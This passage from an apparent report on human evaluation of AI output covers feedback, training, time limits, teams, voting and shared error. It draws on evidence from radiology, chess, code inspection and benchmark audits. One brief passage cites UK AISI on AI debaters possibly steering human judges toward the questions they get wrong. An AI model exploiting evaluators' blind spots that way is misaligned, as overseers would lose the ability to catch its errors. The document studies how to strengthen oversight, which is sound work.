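Training needs someone who can tell the trainee whether a verdict was right. As models improve, fewer people can do this, and trainees who accept corrections from a trainer less accurate than the model can learn to reject good answers. Suppose a trainer is right on 80% of two-choice questions and the model on 95%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 23% of questions, and the trainer will be wrong in 83% of those cases.

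The feedback that remains can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues but didn't wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease he had predicted. Each new case would have seemed to confirm his skill. Kahneman and Klein use the psychologist Robin Hogarth's term "wicked" for environments where feedback misleads in this way.

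AI evaluation can also become a wicked learning environment, where feedback misleads the learner. When an evaluator's approvals shape the next version of a model, the evaluator will like more of that version's answers, and may wrongly take this as a sign that the model has improved and that their own judgement is good. Telling evaluators how often they agree with their colleagues has a similar weakness, because it rewards them for sharing the group's errors.

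Selective checking creates another bias. In an earlier example, evaluators flagged 107 of 1,000 items and passed 893. If the organisation checks only the flagged items, the evaluators learn of 98 false alarms and none of the 11 errors they missed, so they are likely to conclude that they should object less. Checking a random 100 of the passed items would reveal only about one missed error, so when errors are rare, planting known errors provides this feedback with far less checking.

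Even with perfect feedback, a skill learned on one model may not work on the next. In the nurses' case, someone who had learned the signs of infection in adults would sometimes draw the opposite of the right conclusion about a baby. The annotator who took slang and contractions as evidence of a human author was similarly misled by a model that used both. Epoch tested Claude Fable 5.1 in October 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, so an evaluator would have only weeks to use a skill that worked for one version alone. Habits such as trying unusual inputs or tracing a claim to its source probably last longer than knowledge of one model's style, but I know of no direct test of this.

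### Practising on answers that someone else knows

The best response to the loss of feedback is to train people on problems whose answers the organiser knows but withholds until the trainees have given their verdicts. Irving and Askell suggested this arrangement for studying human judges, and it also works for teaching them. The problems only need to be hard for the trainee. For example, a biology graduate can practise judging a model's answers in physics, and a physicist can then supply the right verdicts. This puts the graduate in roughly the position physicists will be in when models surpass them.

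In a training session, the trainee would first judge the model's answer as in a planted-error test, using the methods allowed in real work. The organiser would then immediately reveal the correct answer and show where the reasoning fails. The students in Chan and colleagues' study did not follow this order. Some of the items must be sound, or trainees will learn to object to everything. If trainees can search the web, the answers must not be available there, so new problems are safer than published ones.

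The organiser can also use items with known answers to decide what to teach. The researchers who interviewed the nurses about particular cases confirmed the cues at another hospital, then used them in a course for new nurses. An organiser could do the same with the evaluators who score best, by asking what first made them suspicious of particular items. The organiser should check each reported cue against items with known answers, because people often can't explain their own judgements accurately.

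To find out whether a course works, the organiser needs an untrained comparison group and more data than the study of reasoning transcripts had. If training raises the hit rate from 44% to 54%, an 80% chance of a statistically significant result requires about 390 verdicts on faulty items in each group. Twenty people per group could supply these by judging 20 planted errors each, but verdicts from the same person tend to be alike, so the true requirement is somewhat higher. A second test a few months later would show whether the gain lasts.

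Withheld answers only partly solve the problem, because the training is meant to prepare people for questions that nobody can answer yet. Problems with known answers may be easier in ways that matter, or the model may make different mistakes on them. An organiser can test part of this by training people on easier problems and testing them on harder ones with known answers. If physics graduates who practise on undergraduate problems also get better at judging research-level ones, there is some reason to expect the training to help with still harder problems. If they don't improve on the research-level problems, the organiser should not rely on the training for problems that nobody can solve yet.

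## Giving evaluators more time

Evaluators who know enough to find an error may still miss it if they have too little time. Many of the evaluators described so far had between three and ten minutes per item, and raising that limit is easier than finding or training better people. But it only helps if the time limit is why they miss errors.

Some evaluators have the knowledge they need but not enough time to apply all of it. With another five minutes, a programmer would have tested the code with negative numbers. Other evaluators need a fact they could look up, such as how long a drug keeps once opened. Still others lack a concept. Someone who has never studied topology will not find the gap in a topological proof, even with a whole afternoon to look.

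### Telling the three cases apart

An organiser can find out what her evaluators lack by giving the same items under two or three time limits, with and without access to sources.

| What the evaluator lacks | Longer limit, no sources | Longer limit, with sources |
|---|---|---|
| Time | d′ rises | d′ rises |
| A fact | Little change | d′ rises |
| A concept | Little change | Little change |

She should compare d′ rather than hit rates, since extra time may also make people readier to object.

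Evaluators can't judge an item afresh once they have seen it, so each evaluator should judge each item under only one time limit. Suppose there are 36 items and the limits are 5, 20 and 80 minutes. One group judges items 1–12 under the shortest limit, 13–24 under the middle one and 25–36 under the longest. Two other groups judge the same three sets with the limits rotated, so every item gets verdicts at every limit and each evaluator spends at most 21 hours. A few specialists should judge the items too. If they find an error in five minutes that the others miss in 80, the others probably lack knowledge rather than time.

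### What haste does to people who know their job

Radiologists are already trained for their work, so rushing them isolates the effect of haste fairly well. In a pilot experiment, five radiologists each read 12 abdominal CT scans at their normal speed and 12 of similar difficulty twice as fast. They made 6 major misses in 60 scans at normal speed (10%) and 16 in 60 at double speed (27%). Four of the five did worse when rushed. With so few readers, the size of the effect is very uncertain, but the speed for each scan was chosen at random, so the rushed scans are unlikely to have been harder.

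Some of those extra misses may occur because rushed evaluators are less ready to object. Another fourteen radiologists read batches of images at different speeds and raised fewer false alarms when pressed for time. Nearly all of them coped with half their usual time, but they said they couldn't have kept up that pace.

*AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025) reports that chess players short of time get worse mainly at complex decisions and tend to choose safer moves. For an evaluator, the safe choice may be to approve, or to give a middling score that nobody will question.

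### Why long deliberation looks harmful

Records of how long people chose to spend give a different impression. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a comparison of radiology reports with and without errors. Radiologists spent an average of 25.8 minutes on the CT scans they got wrong and 25.0 on the others. Only 27 CT scans had errors, but nothing suggests the radiologists rushed them.

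In chess, slower decisions tend to be worse. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2022) used a chess program far stronger than any human to judge more than 80,000 moves by professionals in tournament games. Quicker moves were better, even after the researchers accounted for the complexity of the position and the player's remaining time. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) also found more blunders on moves that players had thought about for longer.

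Chess players can play far worse on the moves they spend longest on. *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds* (Regan, 2025) estimates an Elo rating from the quality of a set of moves. Senior players rated between 2000 and 2200 played at about 2860, better than a world champion, on moves that took them up to 30 seconds, but at about 1460 on moves that took five to ten minutes. Eight-year-olds at a world championship also played worse on slow moves, at 650 compared with 2170 on quick ones.

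Sunde and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which a person gathers evidence about the options until one seems clearly better. When the evidence is strong, the person chooses quickly and is usually right. A long delay means that the evidence was weak or conflicting, so the choice is more likely to be wrong despite the extra time. The pattern therefore doesn't show that these players should think less. Measures of complexity capture only part of how hard a choice is, because a position can be hard for a particular player without scoring as complex in a computer analysis.

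Too little time does harm the same players. When Regan's seniors had three minutes or less left on the clock, they played at a rating of about 1540, compared with 2175 overall. Sunde and colleagues also found that, among moves that took equally long, players with more time left made better ones.

An organiser who wants to know whether more time helps therefore has to set the time limits herself. She can still use her records of how long people took to choose which judgments to check again. If an evaluator approves most programs in four minutes but takes twenty-five minutes to approve one, that slow approval is a good candidate.

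### What each doubling of time adds

Extra time usually brings diminishing returns. A simple way to describe this is to suppose that each doubling adds a constant amount, b. After n doublings, an evaluator who started with t₀ minutes has t = 2ⁿ × t₀ minutes and has gained n × b. Since n is log₂(t/t₀),

score(t) = score(t₀) + b × log₂(t/t₀)

Each doubling of the hours adds b, so ten times the hours, or about 3.3 doublings, adds only about 3.3b. A second hour on a one-hour review adds b, while an eleventh hour on a ten-hour review adds log₂(11/10) × b, or about 0.14b.

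Regan's measurements show roughly how much chess players gain from each doubling of their time. A standard game allows about 150 minutes per player for 60 moves. Compared with that, play was 240 Elo points weaker at 25 minutes and 575 weaker at 5 minutes, each give or take about 25. Going from 5 to 25 minutes is 2.3 doublings, at about 144 points each. Going from 25 to 150 minutes is 2.6 doublings, at about 93 points each. A 93-point advantage is enough to score 63% against an otherwise equal opponent. The gain per doubling therefore shrinks as players become less rushed.

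At 93 points per doubling, increasing a player's time from 25 minutes to 250 adds about 310 points. Increasing it from 5 minutes to 50 adds about 430, because the first few doublings relieve severe time pressure. Likewise, tripling evaluators' time should help more if they start with three minutes per item than if they already have an hour.

At the same slope, extra time does little against a much stronger machine. Sunde and colleagues give ratings of 2856 for Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, and 3544 for the program they used as a judge. Closing that gap at 93 points per doubling would take 7.4 doublings, or about 425 hours per game. Even this is optimistic, because the gain per doubling would probably keep shrinking, and people and programs get their ratings from separate pools of opponents. Evaluators have an easier job than the player, since they only have to find a fault in someone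 else's work, so these point figures don't carry over to evaluation. Extra time may still bring similarly diminishing returns.

Strong players may need even less time than Regan's figures imply. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* reports that a top grandmaster played only slightly below his usual strength against about six other grandmasters at once. If that left him a sixth of the usual time per move, Regan's slope would predict a loss of about 240 points. He was a single exceptional player, so Regan's figures are a better guide to people in general. But his result fits the idea that much of an expert's skill lies in recognising familiar patterns. Recognition takes seconds for someone who already knows the patterns, but learning them can't be rushed.

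### When the evaluator needs to look something up

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 2,500 difficult questions for testing AI models, written by specialists in more than a hundred subjects. It reports that reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields spent only three to five minutes on each review on average, and did not have to verify an answer if doing so would take more than five minutes.

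A company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature later had experts check the text-only chemistry and biology questions, with help from its own software. It estimated that published research directly contradicted 29% of the official answers, give or take 3.7 percentage points. Phan and colleagues then commissioned their own checks, in which experts disagreed with 15.4% of answers across the exam and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The figure for those subjects rises to 25% if a question counts as disputed when only one expert dissents, so part of the gap between the audits comes from how they define a disputed question.

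One disputed question was how soon a pharmacist must use a single-dose ampoule after opening it in a sterile environment, and the official answer was one hour. The auditors checked the US pharmacy standard and concluded that the one-hour limit applied to vials, whereas ampoules had to be used immediately. A reviewer who half-remembers the one-hour rule would approve the official answer in seconds. Another ten minutes might help if the reviewer spent them reading the standard, but not if they only thought about the answer for longer.

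The organisers made the reviewers' job harder by accepting only questions that AI models got wrong. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the journal version of the exam paper, reports that about 13,000 questions passed this filter out of more than 70,000 attempts. A question with a wrong official answer passes easily, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong official answers and all of those passed, they would make up 27% of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers. Anyone who uses a strong model's failures to find hard problems should expect the same concentration of mistakes and allow time to check for them.

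A more thorough check changed much of the exam. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the questions using outside specialists, repeated attempts by AI models and a final decision by their own experts. Two independent teams proposed corrections to questions that needed repair. *HLE-Verified* passed 668 questions unchanged (27%), revised 1,143 (46%) and left 689 (28%) as uncertain. Many of the revised questions had unclear wording or missing conditions, so the 46% is not a rate of wrong answers. The errors left by the brief reviews had made AI models look less capable than they were. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or official answer had been wrong.

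Besides allowing more time, Zhai and colleagues added second opinions, new specialists and help from AI models, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from time alone.

### When more time supplies only confidence

The 689 uncertain questions show the limits of extra checking. Some needed an authoritative source that the checkers didn't have, and the experts disagreed about others. Still others required knowledge that nobody on the project had, and Zhai and colleagues labelled each question with the kind of specialist it needed.

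The outsiders who spent half an hour on each GPQA question were in a similar position, as were Recchia's participants, whose 20 minutes of research per question made them more confident even in the AI model's wrong answers. Extra time can therefore do harm when the evaluator lacks the relevant concept, particularly if the developer gives more weight to confident verdicts. If confidence rises between 20 minutes and 80 but d′ stays flat, the organiser should return to the shorter limit and spend the savings on a specialist.

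### AI systems also use extra time

In 2024, METR's RE-Bench compared human experts with AI agents on machine-learning research problems under different time budgets. The agents did better when time was short, but the people gained more from extra hours and eventually overtook them. AI systems' time horizons, meaning the length of task they complete half the time, have grown a great deal since then, so a generous deadline may no longer favour people.

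Models also seem to gain roughly the same amount from each doubling of output length, up to a point. The journal version of the Humanity's Last Exam paper groups models' answers by length, including reasoning. For 2025 models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy rose by a similar amount with each doubling up to about 16,000 tokens, then fell. The paper takes this as a sign that a larger reasoning budget is not always better. But the models, like the chess players, chose how long to think, and they may have written most about the questions they found hardest. Only a test with fixed budgets would show whether the extra reasoning reduced accuracy.

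### Long sessions and rare faults

With more time per item, evaluators also work longer and go longer between faults. If 2% of items are faulty and each item takes ten minutes, an evaluator sees a fault about once every eight hours of work, so a whole day can pass without one.

AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, describes an analysis of how radiologists' reading changed over a session. In the four studies that recorded times, readers spent 9–23% less time per case as the session went on. In the three studies with the longest sessions, they also caught fewer abnormalities or raised fewer false alarms. The researchers warn that readers may have been adapting to the experiments, which contained far more abnormal cases than a clinic would. Because abnormal cases were so common, the results are also weak evidence of how attention holds up when faults are rare.

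Evaluators who find fewer faults late in the day may have become more reluctant to object, or less able to tell faulty items from sound ones. In the earlier batch of 1,000 items, evaluators like Dong's experts would catch 9 of the 20 faulty ones and raise 98 false alarms. If tiredness made them more reluctant to object, so that their false-alarm rate fell from 10% to 5% while their d′ stayed at 1.13, they would catch 6 faulty items (30%) and raise 49 false alarms. If instead their d′ fell to 0.8 and their false-alarm rate stayed at 10%, they would again catch about 6, but still raise 98 false alarms. Breaks and shorter sessions seem the natural remedy for a drop in d′, while a reminder that faults do occur may be enough to correct reluctance to object.

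Planting errors throughout the day can help distinguish between these explanations, provided the organiser scores each hour separately. If one item in ten is a planted error, the evaluator sees one about every 100 minutes, which might also help to keep them alert. Reviewing the planted items takes up a tenth of their working time.

### Judging a few items well or many quickly

Whether extra time makes up for the verdicts lost to it depends on what kind of mistakes the time removes.

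If the mistakes are random, a developer can make up for them with more data. If each verdict is right with probability p, a pattern in the true verdicts appears in the collected ones at 2p − 1 times its real strength. It appears in full when p is 100% and disappears when p is 50%. Detecting a pattern at half strength takes about four times as much data, so n verdicts are roughly as informative as n × (2p − 1)² perfect ones.

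In the earlier example, evaluators could produce either 6,000 ten-minute verdicts or 2,000 half-hour ones in a thousand hours. If 70% of the ten-minute verdicts are right, they are equivalent to 6,000 × 0.4², or 960, perfect verdicts. The half-hour verdicts would have to be right about 85% of the time to match that. For an evaluator who makes both kinds of mistake equally often, tripling the time (1.6 doublings) would have to raise d′ from about 1 to 2. That is a large improvement to expect from people who were not badly rushed at ten minutes.

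The radiologists in the pilot experiment were badly rushed at double speed. They could have read 120 scans at that speed in the time they needed for 60 at their normal pace. But if each major miss counts as a wrong verdict, the 60 careful readings are as useful for training as 38 perfect ones, and the 120 hurried readings only as useful as 26. The slower pace matters far more to the patients, who would have had 32 major misses instead of 6.

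More data does not help with errors that evaluators share. Wen's evaluators tried two or three simple tests per program, and a model trained on 6,000 of their verdicts would learn more reliably which errors those tests miss than a model trained on 2,000. A longer time limit could be worth a large loss of data if it leads people to try unusual inputs, but it is worth very little if they only run more of the same simple tests.

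Evaluators need not spend the same time on every item. Suppose an evaluator has ten hours for 100 items, of which 60 are easy, 30 would benefit from more thought and 10 are too hard for the evaluator however long they take. An even split gives each item six minutes. Spending only three minutes on each at first would leave five hours, enough for another ten minutes on each of the 30. But those are difficult to tell apart from the 10 that are too hard, because the evaluator feels just as uncertain about both. Capping the extra time limits how much is wasted on the 10. Once an evaluator reaches the cap, the item should go to someone who knows different things.

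## Organising evaluators into teams

A colleague with different knowledge may quickly see a fault that one evaluator would miss however long she looked. But every extra person costs money, and a team whose members all miss the same errors is hardly better than one evaluator. An organiser can have evaluators vote independently, let them discuss their votes, divide the subjects among them, or give each person a small part of the work.

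### What a vote can remove

Suppose evaluators are each right about 70% of items and err independently. A majority of five is right when at least three of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

The vote is therefore right about 84% of the time. But the same 70% could also arise if everyone is wrong about the same fifth of the items and each person is right 87.5% of the time on the rest (0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7). A majority of five is then right on about 98% of those remaining items, which is only 79% of the total.

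| Evaluators | Independent errors | Everyone wrong about the same fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 77% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 11 | 92% | 80% |

With this much shared error, a team can't score above 80%, however many evaluators it has. Individual scores are 70% in both columns, so they can't be used to tell which column a team belongs in.

Majority voting can also be the wrong rule. Dong's experts flagged 44% of planted errors and 10% of sound scores, so each was more likely to miss an error than to catch it. If five such evaluators erred independently, a majority would flag only 39% of the errors, fewer than one person working alone, though it would also flag less than 1% of the sound scores. Requiring only two flags out of five would catch 73% of the errors and flag 8% of the sound scores, better than a single evaluator on both measures. The gain would be smaller if evaluators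 tended to make the same mistakes, but the organiser should still choose the number of flags required by comparing the harm from a missed error with the harm from a false alarm.

### Two readers for one mammogram

Breast cancer screening is a good test of second opinions, because cancers are rare and many missed cancers come to light later. Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009), in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, followed up 106,093 mammograms from the Netherlands for two years. A single radiologist caught 63.9% of the cancers. Two radiologists caught 68.8%, compared with the 87% (1 − 0.361²) they would have caught if their errors had been independent and a flag from either had been enough.

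Some of the missed cancers probably weren't visible yet, since tumours can appear between screenings. The second radiologist could also see the first one's opinion, although the readers tried not to look. But a pair of radiographers, who normally take the images, also read each mammogram and flagged about a quarter of the cancers that both radiologists had missed, so at least those cancers were detectable.

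The radiographers also flagged many more healthy women. Adding them to one radiologist raised the hit rate to 75.2% but lowered the share of referred women who had cancer from 37% to 28%. From these figures, d′ is about 2.8 for one radiologist and about 2.9 for either two radiologists or one radiologist with the radiographers. The mixed team therefore caught more cancers than two radiologists mainly because it flagged women more readily.

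The radiologists later reviewed 713 cases that only the radiographers had flagged. They referred 122 of these women, 36 of whom had cancer, and did not refer the rest, 28 of whom also had cancer. A review like this prevents many needless referrals, but it can also dismiss correct warnings that only one group raised.

Second readers should give their verdicts before seeing anyone else's. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied 1.12 million women in England. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman attending her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if the first verdict was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, hiding the verdict made no difference to how often the second reader agreed. A second reader who copies a recall also bypasses arbitration, in which one or more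 other readers settle disagreements.

Hiding the first verdict was associated with slightly fewer false alarms and no clear change in the number of cancers found. Most screening centres either always hid the verdict or never did, so other differences between centres may explain part of this result, but hiding a verdict requires almost no extra resources.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2018) found that the second reader alone caught 627 of 7,055 cancers (8.9%), and that these tended to be smaller and less aggressive. Double reading with arbitration found more cancers than single reading and recalled fewer women. A second opinion therefore doesn't have to increase false alarms, as long as someone else settles disagreements.

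### What each extra reviewer finds

Software companies have long had programmers inspect one another's work for defects. Boodoo, El Emam and colleagues (2000), in *The Optimal Team Size for UML Design Inspections*, give the number of defects that t independent reviewers should find among N, if reviewer i finds each defect with probability pᵢ:

expected finds = N × [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₜ)]

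If each reviewer independently finds 35% of 100 defects, the first finds 35, the second adds 23, the third 15 and the fourth 10. In practice, extra reviewers add less. Boodoo and colleagues describe an experiment in which nine teams of three students inspected the same material. The average team found 35% of the defects and all nine together found 78%, whereas the same calculation predicts 98%. About a fifth of the defects seem to have been too hard for any of the 27 students to find.

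Extra reviewers made even less difference on a commercial project. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to inspections of new code for a telephone company. Over 88 inspections, team size had no significant effect on defects found per thousand lines. According to Boodoo and colleagues, two reviewers did as well as four, but one did worse.

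Shared error probably wasn't the reason, because these reviewers often found completely different defects. Reviewers may have lost some findings in the meetings where they pooled their results, since people can forget a defect or let others talk them out of it. Members of larger teams may also have tried less hard. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes this effect, called social loafing, and notes that when responsibility is shared, nobody can single out one member for a failure. Recording each evaluator's verdict by name should help. The experiment may also have missed a moderate benefit, because a follow-up, *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, reports large variation that team structure did not explain.

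Meetings are also a poor way to find defects. Porter and colleagues cite a study of 50 design inspections in which only about 5% of the defects were first found at the meeting, though another estimate is 25%. An organiser can get most of the benefit by merging the reviewers' written lists.

Boodoo and colleagues simulated teams of up to 15 from the results of 16 professional designers and found no single best size. Larger teams are better when a defect would be expensive to find later, and smaller ones are better when the team has to hold long meetings.

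### Measuring shared error

A planted-error test can give a rough estimate of shared error if several people judge the same items. Let m be the share of items that one evaluator gets wrong on average, and J the share that both members of a randomly chosen pair get wrong. If everyone is wrong about a share s of the items, and each person independently gets a share e of the rest wrong, then

m = s + (1 − s)e

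J = s + (1 − s)e²

Solving these gives

e = (m − J) / (1 − m)

s = 1 − (1 − m) / (1 − e)

In the voting example, m is 0.3. J would be 0.09 if errors were independent, but shared error raises it to 0.2125. From these values, the formulas recover e = 0.125 and s = 0.2. For the Dutch radiologists, m is 0.361 and J is 0.312, so s is about 0.31. That would put the limit for any number of similar radiologists at about 69%, and two of them together had almost reached it.

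Real errors range from obvious to obscure, so this estimate of s is pessimistic. A large group might include someone who finds an error that nearly everyone misses. But majority voting fails on any item that most evaluators get wrong. To find such items, an organiser can collect ten verdicts on each item. If the ten evaluators were each right 70% of the time and erred independently, two or fewer would be right on only about one item in 600. Several such items in a test of 100 are a clear sign that the evaluators share errors.

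When no errors are known in advance, the overlap between reviewers can give a misleading picture of how many there are. Capture–recapture estimates the total by multiplying the numbers of errors two reviewers found and dividing by the number they both found. Suppose a document has 100 errors, 20 of which nobody can see, and each reviewer finds 70. They will have about 61 in common, so the estimate is 70 × 70 / 61, or about 80, which leaves out the 20 that nobody can see. The overlap can also be too small for the method to work. Porter and colleagues abandoned it partly because their reviewers often had no defects in common.

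Shared error can also grow as a model changes. In a post about debate, UK AISI explains that people may be wrong about only a small share of ordinary questions, but AI debaters could steer them towards those questions. If a model changed so that 40% of its outputs fell in the evaluators' blind spot, the limit in the voting example would drop from 80% to 60%.

### Different backgrounds

Once five evaluators with the same blind spot have reached 79% accuracy, hiring more people like them can add only about one percentage point. Suppose instead that the five come from different fields and each is always wrong about a different fifth of the items, but still right 70% of the time overall. On any item, one person is certain to be wrong, so the majority is right if at least three of the other four are right, which happens 92% of the time. This is better than the 84% from independent errors because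 no two people have the same blind spot.

Real evaluators' blind spots overlap, so the gain would be smaller. The mix also has to suit the voting rule. With three evaluators from one field and two from another, the three always outvote the two on items the majority's field gets wrong. In this example the vote is right only 72% of the time, which is worse than with five people from the same field. An organiser with a lopsided team should treat a minority's objection as a reason to check further.

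Training can also make a team more or less varied. A course that teaches everyone to look for the same tricks may raise individual hit rates while leaving the team with the same blind spots. The organiser could instead aim for the kind of variety that helped the five annotators of AI-written articles by teaching some evaluators to try unusual inputs and others to trace claims to their sources, then check whether J falls.

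### Discussing the votes

A majority vote ignores how confident each evaluator is. Suppose two evaluators are each 60% sure that an item is faulty (odds of 1.5 to 1), while a third is 90% sure that it is sound (9 to 1). A majority vote would reject the item. If sound and faulty items are equally common, the evaluators' errors are independent, and their confidence is accurate, the combined odds that the item is sound are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1. Confidence-weighted voting would therefore accept it.

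Pairs of people can do something similar by talking. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, showed pairs two brief displays, one of which contained a patch with slightly higher contrast. Each person decided alone which display it was in, and the two then discussed any disagreement until they settled on an answer. If s₁ and s₂ are their individual sensitivities, the results fitted a model in which the pair's sensitivity is

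(s₁ + s₂) / √2

Two equally good observers are therefore about 1.4 times as sensitive together as either is alone. But if one is less than about 41% as sensitive as the other, the pair does worse than its better member, because the weaker person's confidence counts for too much. Bahrami and colleagues tested this by secretly making the display harder to see for one member, and most pairs below the 41% threshold did worse than their better member. If the same formula applied to d′, two evaluators at 1.13 would reach 1.6 together, while a pair at 2.0 and 0.5 would reach only 1.8.

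The pairs gained only when they talked, but they didn't need to be told the right answers. This is encouraging for evaluators, who rarely get feedback, and AISI suggests trying similar techniques with people who rate AI output. However, each experiment had only 11 to 15 pairs, and the task, spotting a faint pattern, takes no specialist knowledge. Two evaluators with the same misconception would probably just make each other more confident.

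Larger crowds can benefit from discussion if they split into small groups. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then had a minute to agree on each of four answers. The average of four groups' answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's independent estimates. One group's answer was no better than the average of five independent estimates, so the advantage came from combining several groups.

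Discussion made people's estimates more alike within groups but more different between groups. When people revised their own estimates afterwards, averaging estimates from people in different groups gave 26% less error than averaging those from whole groups. On questions they had not discussed, a second attempt reduced the crowd's error by less than 3%. An organiser with twenty evaluators should therefore probably hold four small discussions instead of one large meeting.

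Discussion did not improve accuracy in an experiment closer to AI evaluation. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people read a debate between two AI models and chose between two statements about a scientific or technological development. The debate counts as AI assistance, but the discussion that followed involved only people. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after. When the researchers combined people's separate answers, a majority vote was right 62.5% of the time and a confidence-weighted vote 65.3%, compared with about 61% for individuals. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

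People in Buenos Aires could contribute different bits of general knowledge, whereas Carro and colleagues' participants had all just read the same debate and may have had little to tell one another. Discussion should help most when people know different things, but groups are often bad at sharing that knowledge.

### Facts that only one person knows

*Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example with three people judging a suspect. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows a different exonerating fact. Each person therefore votes guilty. Together they know two incriminating facts and three exonerating ones, so they should acquit. Confidence weighting doesn't help, because it counts the same incriminating evidence three times.

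Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. A group could solve it by sharing all the facts, but *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* reports that people are more likely to mention and repeat facts that everyone already knows. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a review of 65 studies in which groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. Larger groups talked for longer, but did not necessarily bring out more of the facts that only one person knew. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes paid people for choosing the best candidate, but their groups still chose that candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

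Suppose three evaluators review a report from an AI system. All three notice that it is well written and cites good sources, and each also finds a different small anomaly. An evaluator who knows of only one anomaly might approve the report, although the three together would justify rejecting it. Before anyone gives a verdict, the evaluators should write down what they found, and someone should read out the points that appear on only one list. This procedure matters less for a program that crashes, because one evaluator can show the others the crash.

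### Dividing the work by subject

Specialists can catch errors that no number of generalists would find, but if each specialist checks only their own subject, nobody else can catch what they miss. Suppose a report's errors fall equally into three subjects. Three generalists who each find half of all the errors would together find 88% if their misses were independent. Three specialists who each find 80% of the errors in their own subject, and none elsewhere, would together find 80%.

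The specialists do better when the generalists all miss the same errors. If 40% of the errors require knowledge that no generalist has, and each generalist still finds half of all the errors, the three together find only about 60%. An organiser should therefore measure how much the generalists' misses overlap before replacing them with specialists. Porter and colleagues suggest that software teams rarely divide responsibilities because many consider it too risky to lose the overlap in what reviewers check.

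Specialists who each check only their own subject can also miss errors in how the subjects are combined. In a malpractice case, a doctor could correctly approve a report's description of the treatment and a lawyer its statement of the law, even though the report applies the legal standard for a different kind of treatment. Someone has to check how the parts fit together, and specialists should see one another's conclusions after recording their own.

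### Splitting a judgement into small parts

If people could judge a long piece of work by each checking a small part, no one would need the time or knowledge to understand the whole. This idea is called factored cognition. The research organisation Ought (2020) tested it with arguments about film reviews.

An expert read a whole review and made a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then supported it with smaller claims and short quotations, and another expert added quotations that might undermine them. Each judge saw only one step, such as a smaller claim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. The team accepted the main claim only if every step seemed likely to hold.

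Ought analysed 49 arguments and 2,722 judgements. Accuracy was 55% when judges saw only the main claim, 65% when they also saw quotations, and 69% when the argument had another layer of smaller claims. With the extra layer, the team accepted one of the 25 false claims, but only 10 of the 24 true ones. Ought chose the rules for combining judgements after seeing the results, and other rules gave accuracy as low as 55% with the extra layer. Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the method works.

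Requiring every step to pass also makes false alarms add up. If judges wrongly reject 10% of sound steps, a sound argument with four steps passes 66% of the time and one with 20 steps only 12%. For 90% of sound 20-step arguments to pass, judges could wrongly reject only about 0.5% of steps. Adding judges to each step could reduce random mistakes, but not mistakes caused by seeing too little of the argument.

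Judges often failed to notice missing evidence. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting steps showed that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading. But no step showed that the reviewer was glad because of the film's politics, and the reviewer was actually pleased about its artistic treatment of history. Ought found that missing evidence contributed to eight of the nine false claims the team accepted under one set of rules.

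Context was also hard to break into short quotations. One review called a group of activists "kids" and "brats", which seemed to support a claim that they were in high school. Other parts of the review suggested that they were immature adults, but no short quotation could show this. Ought proposed letting critics explain their objections in their own words and breaking arguments into smaller steps, but had not tested either change.

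A team can divide a judgement well when a checker can settle each part using only the material in front of them, and the parts together settle the whole. This is true of checking a proof with every step written out, a list of calculations, or a list of citations against their sources. Checking a program is harder to divide, because two functions can each work as described and still fail together. It is very hard to divide a judgement of whether a story is moving or a research plan is sensible.

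The faulty experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran for Epoch falls between these cases. Someone who checked only the settings might have thought the output limit was reasonable, and someone who checked only the results might have believed the failures were real, but a person who saw both could see the error. To test whether such work can be split up, an organiser can plant some errors that are visible within one part and others that appear only when two parts are compared, then give the same items to a divided team and to people who read everything. If the divided team misses mainly the errors that span two parts, at least one evaluator should read the whole piece.

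## Checklists, scoring guides, formulas and proof checkers

An evaluator who reads all of a long piece of work can still forget an obvious check or give too much weight to a trivial fault. Decision aids take over parts of evaluation that people do unreliably. The table starts with the aids that replace the least judgement.

| Aid | What it replaces | What the evaluator still does | When to use it |
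|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Remembering what to check | Makes each check | People know how to find a fault but sometimes forget to look |
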